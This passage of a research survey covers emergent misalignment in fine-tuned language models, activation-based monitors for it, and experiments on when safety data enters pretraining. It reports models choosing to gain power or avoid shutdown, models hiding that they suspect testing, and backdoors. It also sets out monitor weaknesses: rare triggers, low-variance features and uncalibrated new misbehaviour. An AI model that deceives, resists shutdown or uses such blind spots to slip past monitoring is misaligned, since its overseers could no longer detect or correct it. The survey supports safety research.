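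Turner and colleagues reported such a transition later that year. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small adapter alongside them. In the smallest version, of rank 1, the adapter for a layer consists of two vectors, A and B:

new output = old output + constant × (A · input) × B

Everything the layer learns is then in the direction B that the adapter adds and the inputs A to which it responds. One can follow either vector, v, through training and measure how sharply its path bends:

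bend at step t = cosine between (v at t − 5) − (v at t) and (v at t + 5) − (v at t)

The bend is −1 if the vector moves in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle and +1 if it reverses direction. In the 2025 work, a sharp turn accompanied the change from aligned to misaligned behaviour. If this held generally, developers could watch a few vectors without generating and grading text.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this with Qwen2.5-14B. They used 6,000 questions about money, each with a risky and a safe answer. They trained the model in three phases of about 700 steps each, on either risky, safe, then risky answers or safe, risky, then safe answers, and saved the adapter every five steps. Training on the risky answers did produce misalignment. In the first phase the path also turned sharply at around step 200, but Rao and colleagues saw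 no correlation between this turn and the misalignment scores. In later phases the path had many peaks and troughs instead of a single sharp turn, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

They also found that most of the model's apparent resistance to becoming misaligned again came from a difference in answer length. At first, 40 safe examples seemed enough to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky answers didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round did make the model misaligned again.

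Rao and colleagues copied the rank-1 adapter, its scale and its learning rate from earlier work, so these settings probably don't explain why the results differ. But they used only one of Turner and colleagues' five datasets, and they added the second and third phases. They also tried a larger, rank-32 adapter on all parts of the network. The later phases are weak evidence against a transition, because if the sharp turn happens when the adapter first learns a misaligned direction, there is no reason for it to happen again once the direction is there.

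The mismatch in the first phase is more damaging to the original claim, but the claim could still be right for its own setup. The paper compares the turn in the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 adapter, and the two adapters may not change at the same time. Even so, a signal this hard to reproduce in a similar setup is of little use for monitoring training.

### When does misalignment begin?

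Even without a sharp internal change, misalignment might begin at a predictable point. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models for misalignment. Each model was trained on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, with two random seeds. A model counted as misaligned if the insecure version did significantly worse than the secure version on 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, met this standard with both seeds, and three more met it with one. The table shows the last checkpoint before misalignment, in runs of about 40 steps.

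| Model | Last safe step | Share of coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B, first seed | 24 | 97% |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 32 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 36 | 98.5% |

Misalignment came after most of the task learning, so developers could often avoid it by stopping early. Schreiber and Goldstein report that another 2025 study, by Arnold and Lörch, found a similar order, with changes in style and persona peaking first and alignment declining last. Alignment made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour in that study, so a monitor that measured total change would mostly respond to style.

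The order of the stages is more regular than their timing. The last safe step ranged from 8 to 36 across models, and for Qwen3-235B it doubled with a different seed. Schreiber and Goldstein found these steps by testing behaviour at each checkpoint, and a monitor is meant to reduce that testing.

The choice of questions also affects the onset. In the original study, the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Rao and colleagues used the same eight questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the rate also depends on which model grades the answers and where the threshold is set, and that two models with the same rate can be misaligned in quite different ways.

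### Persona vectors and other alarms

Gradual changes can still be detected. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed in 2025 to track a model's activations along persona vectors during fine-tuning. If the average moves towards "evil", the model is probably learning the wrong thing from the training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers can also intervene by adding the same vector to the activations during training. Because the added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, the weights don't have to supply that push to fit the data, so the model learns less of the trait.

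Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, compared an evil vector of this kind with their own monitor, which uses directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The monitor works in three steps.

1. Before fine-tuning, the researchers compute a direction for each trait by comparing the model's activations under instructions to show the trait and instructions to show its opposite.
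2. Every ten training steps, they average the activations over 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average has moved along each direction.
3. A statistical model turns the seven numbers into a predicted misalignment rate, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The statistical model learns from earlier fine-tuning runs whose misalignment the researchers have measured. The test covered 36 new runs of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on three datasets that the statistical model had not seen. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning their measured misalignment rate was above 6%.

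| What the monitor measures | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Evil persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change in activations | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector flagged nearly every dangerous checkpoint, but also a quarter of the safe ones. The seven-trait monitor did better partly because it used a random forest, which can pick up combinations of traits. With the simple linear regression used for the persona vector, it missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The choice of traits also matters, since the random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities,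 such as humour and formality.

To check that the monitor doesn't just respond to any fine-tuning, Nghiem and colleagues trained models on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sensible answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of safe ones.

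This is good evidence that misalignment leaves a measurable trace in activations, even if the transition in the adapter doesn't reproduce. The monitor also needs fewer resources than behavioural tests to detect misalignment, but it gave almost no advance warning. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before misalignment crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and after it in four.

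*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a signal that may be more sensitive. A persona feature from a sparse autoencoder became active when 5% of the training data were incorrect, even though tests showed no misalignment at that level. The result compares amounts of incorrect data rather than points in training, so it doesn't show how much earlier the feature would give warning within a single run.

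The seven-trait monitor also transferred poorly to some new settings. After full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, it missed every dangerous checkpoint at first, and it missed 16.4% after the researchers recalibrated it on runs of that model. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when monitoring began, which is a serious gap if a problem can start in pretraining.

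### Why simple features crowd out complex ones

Monitors that look for the largest changes have another weakness. Lampinen and colleagues found that features which are easy to compute, or which a network learns early, take up more of its activations than their use warrants. This happened even in the network described earlier, which learned to report both an easy and a hard property perfectly. To measure how much room a feature takes up, they predicted the activations from the feature alone:

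share of a feature = 1 − (variance left after predicting from the feature) / (total variance)

Suppose a network represents two properties, a and b, each of which is +1 or −1 equally often, and that its activations are (3a, b). The variance is 9 along the first direction and 1 along the second, so a accounts for 90% of the variance and b for 10%. Both may matter equally for the output, but someone who uses principal component analysis (PCA) and keeps only the direction with the most variance will see a and lose b completely.

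Something similar happened in the real network. Its two largest components were enough to read the easy property perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the analysis included at least four components. The easy property's share kept growing while the network was learning the hard one, long after the network had mastered the easy one. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap, so the gap is partly due to the order of learning. Frequency also mattered, since a property present in 10% of the examples had a smaller share than an equally difficult one present in half of them.

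The bias has exceptions. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although they had learned colour first. With some training settings, small networks represented the hard property slightly more strongly by the end of training. Lampinen and colleagues studied fairly small networks with known tasks, so the size of the effect in a language model is uncertain.

Where the bias holds, a monitor might detect changes in simple, common features, such as tone, and miss changes in a complex one, such as willingness to deceive when nobody is checking. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem in principle, because they are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, and capturing the features with the most variance reduces that error most. A probe for the complex feature avoids the problem, but developers have to know what to look for. They also can't use the same alarm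 threshold for every feature. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, a smaller push was enough to reverse the answer about the hard property, so a small change along a complex feature can matter as much as a large change along a simple one.

The 2026 monitoring results are consistent with this explanation, because the seven main directions of change and the autoencoder both missed far more than the seven traits did. But the results don't confirm it, because seven components chosen for how well they predicted misalignment in earlier runs missed 19.8%, which the bias towards high variance can't fully explain.

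### Forecasts, seeds and false alarms

To monitor training by stages, developers have to write down before the run which measure should pass which threshold, and when, because they can always find some pattern in the curves afterwards. For pretraining, they could base this forecast on the n-gram stages and induction heads. A run that never formed induction heads would clearly have gone wrong, but the loss would probably show that too. Forecasts for honesty or power-seeking would be much harder to write.

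The forecast also needs a margin of error, which depends on how much the timing varies between runs. The last safe steps for Qwen3-235B were 12 and 24 in two runs with different seeds. If the timing follows a bell curve, a 95% prediction interval for a third run is 18 ± 132 steps, which is far too wide to be useful in a run of about 40 steps. With ten earlier runs and the same spread, the interval would be 18 ± 20, which still covers nearly the whole run.

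Developers train their largest models only once, so they would have to estimate the variation between runs from smaller models, which is risky because size had no consistent effect on when models reached the n-gram stages. Biderman and colleagues note that mechanisms are often consistent across sizes and checkpoints even though the neurons that carry them out change. A forecast about what a model can do with repeated text, for instance, should therefore be more reliable than one about a particular neuron.

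False alarms add up quickly. Suppose a developer checks five traits at 100 checkpoints, and each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm:

5 × 100 × 0.02 = 10 false alarms per run

If the checks are independent, the chance of completing a run without a false alarm is about 1 in 24,000. If one run in twenty develops a real problem and the monitor always catches it, there will be about 200 false alarms for every real problem. Requiring two alarms in a row for the same trait would cut the expected number of false alarms per run from ten to 0.2, but only if errors at neighbouring checkpoints are unrelated. They usually are related, because the model changes little from one checkpoint to the next.

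False alarms may be less of a problem in practice than this suggests. All five in the main test by Nghiem and colleagues came from runs that later became dangerous, so the warnings would still have been useful to a developer. None came from the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those runs all used the same data, sequences of numbers, so they are weak evidence about safe fine-tuning in general.

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what developers do in response. If monitoring flags ten of 100 checkpoints, running behavioural tests on those ten takes less work than testing all 100, but no developer would stop an expensive pretraining run ten times on the same evidence.

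### Behaviour that almost never shows

The most worrying behaviour may be rare and conditional. A model with a backdoor, for example, behaves normally until a particular phrase appears. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the bad behaviour, a set of 115 prompts has a 1.1% chance of containing a trigger, and a 95% chance would require about 30,000 prompts. Even if one of the 115 triggered it, averaging over all of them would shrink the change to less than 1% of its size on that prompt. Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden backdoors or models that recognise when they are being tested.

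Behaviour that appears only in rare conditions would probably also account for little of the network's activations, as rare and complex features tend to. It may form late too, if training favours learning what is useful most often over learning rare exceptions. Some conditional behaviour may need no new structure. A model that can already write dishonest characters and recognise an incentive might start to deceive after a small change in how it connects the two, which a search for phase transitions could easily miss.

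Developers who suspect that certain training examples contain a trigger might still see an early sign if they follow the loss on those examples alone. Kangaslahti and colleagues followed the loss on individual tokens and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. Developers could also include possible triggers in the monitor's prompts.

Calibration is harder because it relies on examples from earlier dangerous runs. In one test, Nghiem and colleagues removed whole categories of harmful data from the calibration set. The monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the three sets of harmful advice were removed, but 68% when the extreme-sports data was removed as well. Developers would have no calibration examples for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet produced on purpose.

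### What developers do now

Anthropic's interpretability researchers have moved towards monitoring, though not by forecasting stages. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) says the team used to aim for a full understanding of how networks work and now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the need to catch misaligned behaviour as it happens, in both training and deployment. Another is that reading what a model writes may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

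Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the activation the description must have captured.

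Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool helped developers find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. They examined a nearly finished model and did not compare its training with an expected course. They could also apply the tool to earlier checkpoints, without choosing in advance which traits to look for. But because the tool is trained to reconstruct accurately, its descriptions may also favour the features that contribute most to what it reconstructs.

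## Does it matter when in training safety data is introduced?

If early learning shapes what a network learns later, developers might prevent some problems by putting text about harm, honesty and good conduct at the start of pretraining instead of the end. Experiments since 2025 have tested this, and the results depend on which kind of safety was measured.

### Early damage that lasts

A kitten that cannot use one eye early in life may never see well with it, even if the eye later works normally. Biologists call this early window a critical period. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) looked for one in image classifiers. Each network trained first on CIFAR-10 photographs blurred by shrinking them from 32 × 32 to 8 × 8 pixels and enlarging them again, then on sharp ones for 160 more epochs (passes over the dataset). If the blur lasted longer than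 about 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up with one trained only on sharp photographs, and its final error was up to three times as high.

In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and little or none late in training.

Networks first trained on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels recovered fully. Starting with white noise instead of pictures did some lasting harm, but less than starting with blurred pictures. Achille and colleagues explain that noise contains no information about pictures, while blurred pictures fit the network to pictures without fine detail.

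To explain the timing, they measured the Fisher information of the weights, which is high when small changes to the weights would change the predictions a lot:

Fisher information = ⟨ |gradient of log p(y|x)|² ⟩

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives label y for picture x, and the average is over pictures and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. In normal training this quantity rose steeply and then fell while accuracy was still slowly improving. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell in much the same way. Blur also shifted the strongest connections from the middle layers to the top one. They shifted back if the blur ended early, but hardly moved if it ended late.

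*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) found similar damage in networks with two image pathways. When one pathway received blurred images early in training, the network never learned to combine the two pathways as well as it otherwise would have. The impairment was greatest in deeper networks.

Taken literally, these results are a poor argument for introducing safety data early. Networks suffered lasting damage from changes to fine detail but recovered from high-level changes, which are presumably more like values. The critical period also lasts much longer than the stage in which networks rely on simple statistics. In the experiments with imitation datasets, means and covariances were enough to explain ResNet18's accuracy for only 0.13 epochs.

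### Four starting points

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested the timing directly. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, using safety interventions from Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*:

- a language model rewrites harmful web pages so that they explain the harm
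- it turns the worst pages into dialogues in which someone refuses a request, or into moral lessons
- a special tag appears at about 5% of the positions in harmful text

The interventions began at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model saw only text that a classifier had rated safe. All models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of refusal.

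The researchers generated answers in two ways. Ordinary decoding picks each token at random from the ten most likely, in proportion to their probabilities. SafeBeam, the safety-guided method, extends ten candidate answers in steps. At each step it discards the half most likely to be followed by the harm tag and continues with the most probable of the rest. The table shows which starting point gave the fewest harmful answers.

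| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on mathematics | about 20% | 0% |
| Against optimised attack strings | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

The attack strings are meaningless characters added to a request, which a program adjusts until the model tends to begin its reply with "Sure".

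Starting the altered mixture at 0% of training gives the model 600 billion tokens of it, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for one at 60%. SafeBeam relies on the model having learned what the tag means, so more exposure could explain why it usually did best with the earliest start. More exposure can't explain why later starts did better under ordinary decoding. Sam and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary safe text first makes the later safety training more durable, but they didn't test this explanation.

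A linear probe separated harmful from harmless text most easily in the model whose interventions started at 0% of training, but that model was not the one that behaved most safely under ordinary decoding. Starting early did not make the models less capable. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% for 20%, 35.6% for 60% and 36.1% with no interventions.

The evidence for a best time to start adding safety data is still limited. The error bars for ordinary decoding come from generating answers five times, not from repeating the pretraining, so they don't show how much two pretraining runs with the same start time would differ.

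### The same text, early or late

A fairer test would give every model the same safety text and vary only when it appears. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues came close to this in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (August 2026). They wrote a constitution, a document of principles for the assistant, and had a language model comment on about 10% of the pretraining documents. Each comment responds to the document in the first person, as the future assistant might, and cites relevant principles. Half of the commented text was harmful and half harmless. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text.

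One model trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another trained on them only in midtraining, the last stage of pretraining, when the learning rate falls. The commented documents appeared again in the second model's midtraining, but it trained only on the comments because it had already trained on the documents. Both models therefore trained on the same tokens, and they had the same SFT on 300,000 conversations.

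The researchers tested how well the models followed the constitution, including on a harder set of questions, and whether the models preferred the safer option in unfamiliar dilemmas. In one dilemma, an AI finds fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must decide whether to report them. The table shows the early model's lead over the late one in percentage points.

| Model and training text | Dilemmas | Harder constitution questions |
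|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | about 4 | about 7 |
| 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 19 | 14 |

The late comments made models as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around their refusals) as the early ones did, or slightly more so. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure strengthens the refusals learned in SFT. So timing seems to matter more for which option a model prefers than for whether it refuses.

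Some of what the model learned in pretraining clearly survived SFT. When the researchers removed every SFT example that cited a particular principle, the early model still cited it 21% as often as it did after full SFT. A model trained without the comments never cited it. But the advantage on dilemmas appeared only when the SFT answers matched the persona in the comments. When SFT used ordinary answers to the same prompts, the early training had little effect on the model's choices in the dilemmas.

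Further training on chemistry weakened all the models' values, though the early model kept its lead. It also raised the success rate of direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the early comments did not clearly protect against this. Mixing 3,000 safety examples into the 60,000 chemistry examples brought the rate back to about 2%.

Each dilemma has two options. The researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to each option, because models this small often hedge or refuse when they answer freely. The results therefore show preferences between written options, not how the models would act if given tools and a goal.

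### Text about harm and text about AI

Two other studies mainly changed the content of pretraining. Maini and colleagues kept the architecture, training settings and post-training the same, except that models with harm tags also saw some tagged examples in SFT. Before any post-training, the standard model gave harmful completions to 44% of the test prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained model. After safety training, all the models answered almost no harmful requests, but the difference reappeared when they were trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The standard model then answered 38.8% of harmful requests, compared with 8.4% for the model with all the interventions.

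The researchers also added the changes to the text one at a time, without the tags:

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing harmful text made the model less safe, probably because it never learned what to avoid. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that regularly inserts short safety reflections into pretraining text. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, this method also made attacks less successful, including attacks by fine-tuning.

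*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the text about AI in models' training data. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and added synthetic documents, such as news articles and stories, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. All models had the same SFT and DPO. In the test, models chose between two actions, one of which was misaligned (for example, it would help an AI gain power or avoid shutdown). The table shows how often they chose the misaligned action.

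| When the documents appear | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| In an extra 1 billion tokens at the very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% |

The effect carried over to questions on topics that the synthetic documents had not covered. On those questions, the misalignment rate after post-training was 29.2% without the documents and 9.6% with documents throughout. The effect also persisted through further training on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions.

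Late documents had the largest effect at first but lost more of it in post-training. Early learning may therefore be more durable, but the gap between inserting documents throughout training and inserting them at the very end depends on the prompt. When the system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless, the misalignment rates were 9.3% and 9.4% respectively.

The results for documents about badly behaved AIs fit less well with a simple rule that early text has the strongest influence. When these documents appeared throughout pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action 26.9% of the time after post-training, less often than the model trained without them. When they appeared only in midtraining or at the very end, the rate was about 45%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training.

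### Amount, context or order

Early safety data may help because the model trains on more of it, because it appears in more varied contexts, or because it comes first. Maini and colleagues report that models with harm tags in pretraining answered about 8% of harmful requests after training on mathematics, compared with about 30% when the tags appeared only in fine-tuning. But pretraining contains far more tagged text, on far more subjects, than fine-tuning, so this result can't establish that order matters.

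Comparing documents spread throughout pretraining with documents added at its end can't isolate the effect of timing either, because the model that saw them throughout got eleven times as many synthetic tokens. The two versions that introduced the documents late used equal amounts, and the later one did better. However, the documents made up half of the text in the final stage and only 1% in midtraining, so their concentration could explain the difference.

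Synthetic Persona Pretraining is the only one of these designs that matches both the amount of safety text and its contexts, since the same comments follow the same passages. Its 19-point gap is therefore the best evidence that timing matters for values. But the early comments were spread over all of pretraining, and most of them came when the learning rate was higher. Either difference could have contributed to the gap even if the order of the text doesn't matter.

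To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could put all the comments into a single tenth of pretraining, choose a different tenth in each run, and keep the learning rate constant. If coming first matters, the earliest tenth should give the best results. Repeating each run from several random starts would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Values and word pairs

The theory of simple statistics gives a reason to doubt that the very first tokens matter. Compare two texts:

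- Free the innocent. Jail the guilty.
- Free the guilty. Jail the innocent.

Apart from capital letters, the two texts contain the same words and the same pairs of neighbouring words. A model that predicts each word only from the one before it would learn the same thing from both, although they recommend opposite actions. It could learn that "jail" and "guilty" are common words in texts about justice, but not whom to jail.

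But this stage is short. Pythia's predictions began to move away from word-pair statistics after at most about 540 million tokens, or 0.09% of a 600-billion-token run. In Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the first 540 million tokens would contain only about 3 million of the 2.7 billion tokens of comments, so the model would lose almost nothing even if it learned nothing about values from them. In these experiments, adding data from the start is therefore mostly the same as adding it from early in training.

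The n-gram stage doesn't explain why introducing safety data 20% or 60% of the way through training worked best under ordinary decoding. By 20%, the models in that experiment had seen 120 billion tokens. In other models, induction heads, moral meaning in context and persona vectors all appeared within about the first 13 billion tokens. If the model only needed to understand sentences first, starting at 2% or 3% should be late enough. No one has tested a starting point in that range.

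Early safety text could also do harm. A model that mostly reacts to individual words might learn from it to link alarming words with refusal, much as blur misled the image classifiers about fine detail. But those classifiers recovered if the blur ended soon enough, and a language model has nearly all of pretraining left to learn from context.

The harm tag may be an exception. It is a single token that appears among harmful words, so even a model that relies on simple statistics could begin to learn which words it appears with. This fits the finding that SafeBeam works best with the earliest start, but an earlier start also means more tagged text, which explains the finding equally well.

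### The case for fixing problems later

Post-training takes much less compute to repeat than pretraining. Each pretraining run by Sam and colleagues took 32 GPUs six to seven days, or about 5,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning took about 16 GPU-hours. A developer could repeat the fine-tuning some 300 times with the compute used for one pretraining run. This matters because people discover new jailbreaks after a model's release, and developers revise their principles.

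Late pretraining is a compromise between the two. Tice and colleagues estimate that training one of their models from scratch costs about $35,000. Based on their share of the text, the extra billion tokens at the end would account for less than $100 of that, but they produced most of the improvement. Adding documents late also lets developers try different ones on an existing model.

These figures exaggerate how much extra work early safety data requires for a developer who is about to pretrain a new model anyway. The added comments in Synthetic Persona Pretraining lengthened the training text by only about half a percent, although generating them also took computing time. The bigger drawback is that the developer has to choose the text before seeing how the model behaves. Small trial runs may not help much with that choice, because the advantage on dilemmas was about 19 points in the larger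 model but only about 4 in the smaller one.

Introducing safety data early also doesn't remove the need for later fixes. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and all of them became broadly misaligned, including those trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Methods used during fine-tuning, such as steering activations, remain better defences against this problem.

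The strongest reason to introduce safety data early is that further training can undo safety training added late, as the mathematics experiment showed. A developer who controls all further training can mix in safety examples, which restored refusals after the chemistry training. Someone who downloads an open model and fine-tunes it may not do this, so early safety data is probably most valuable in models whose weights the developer plans to release.
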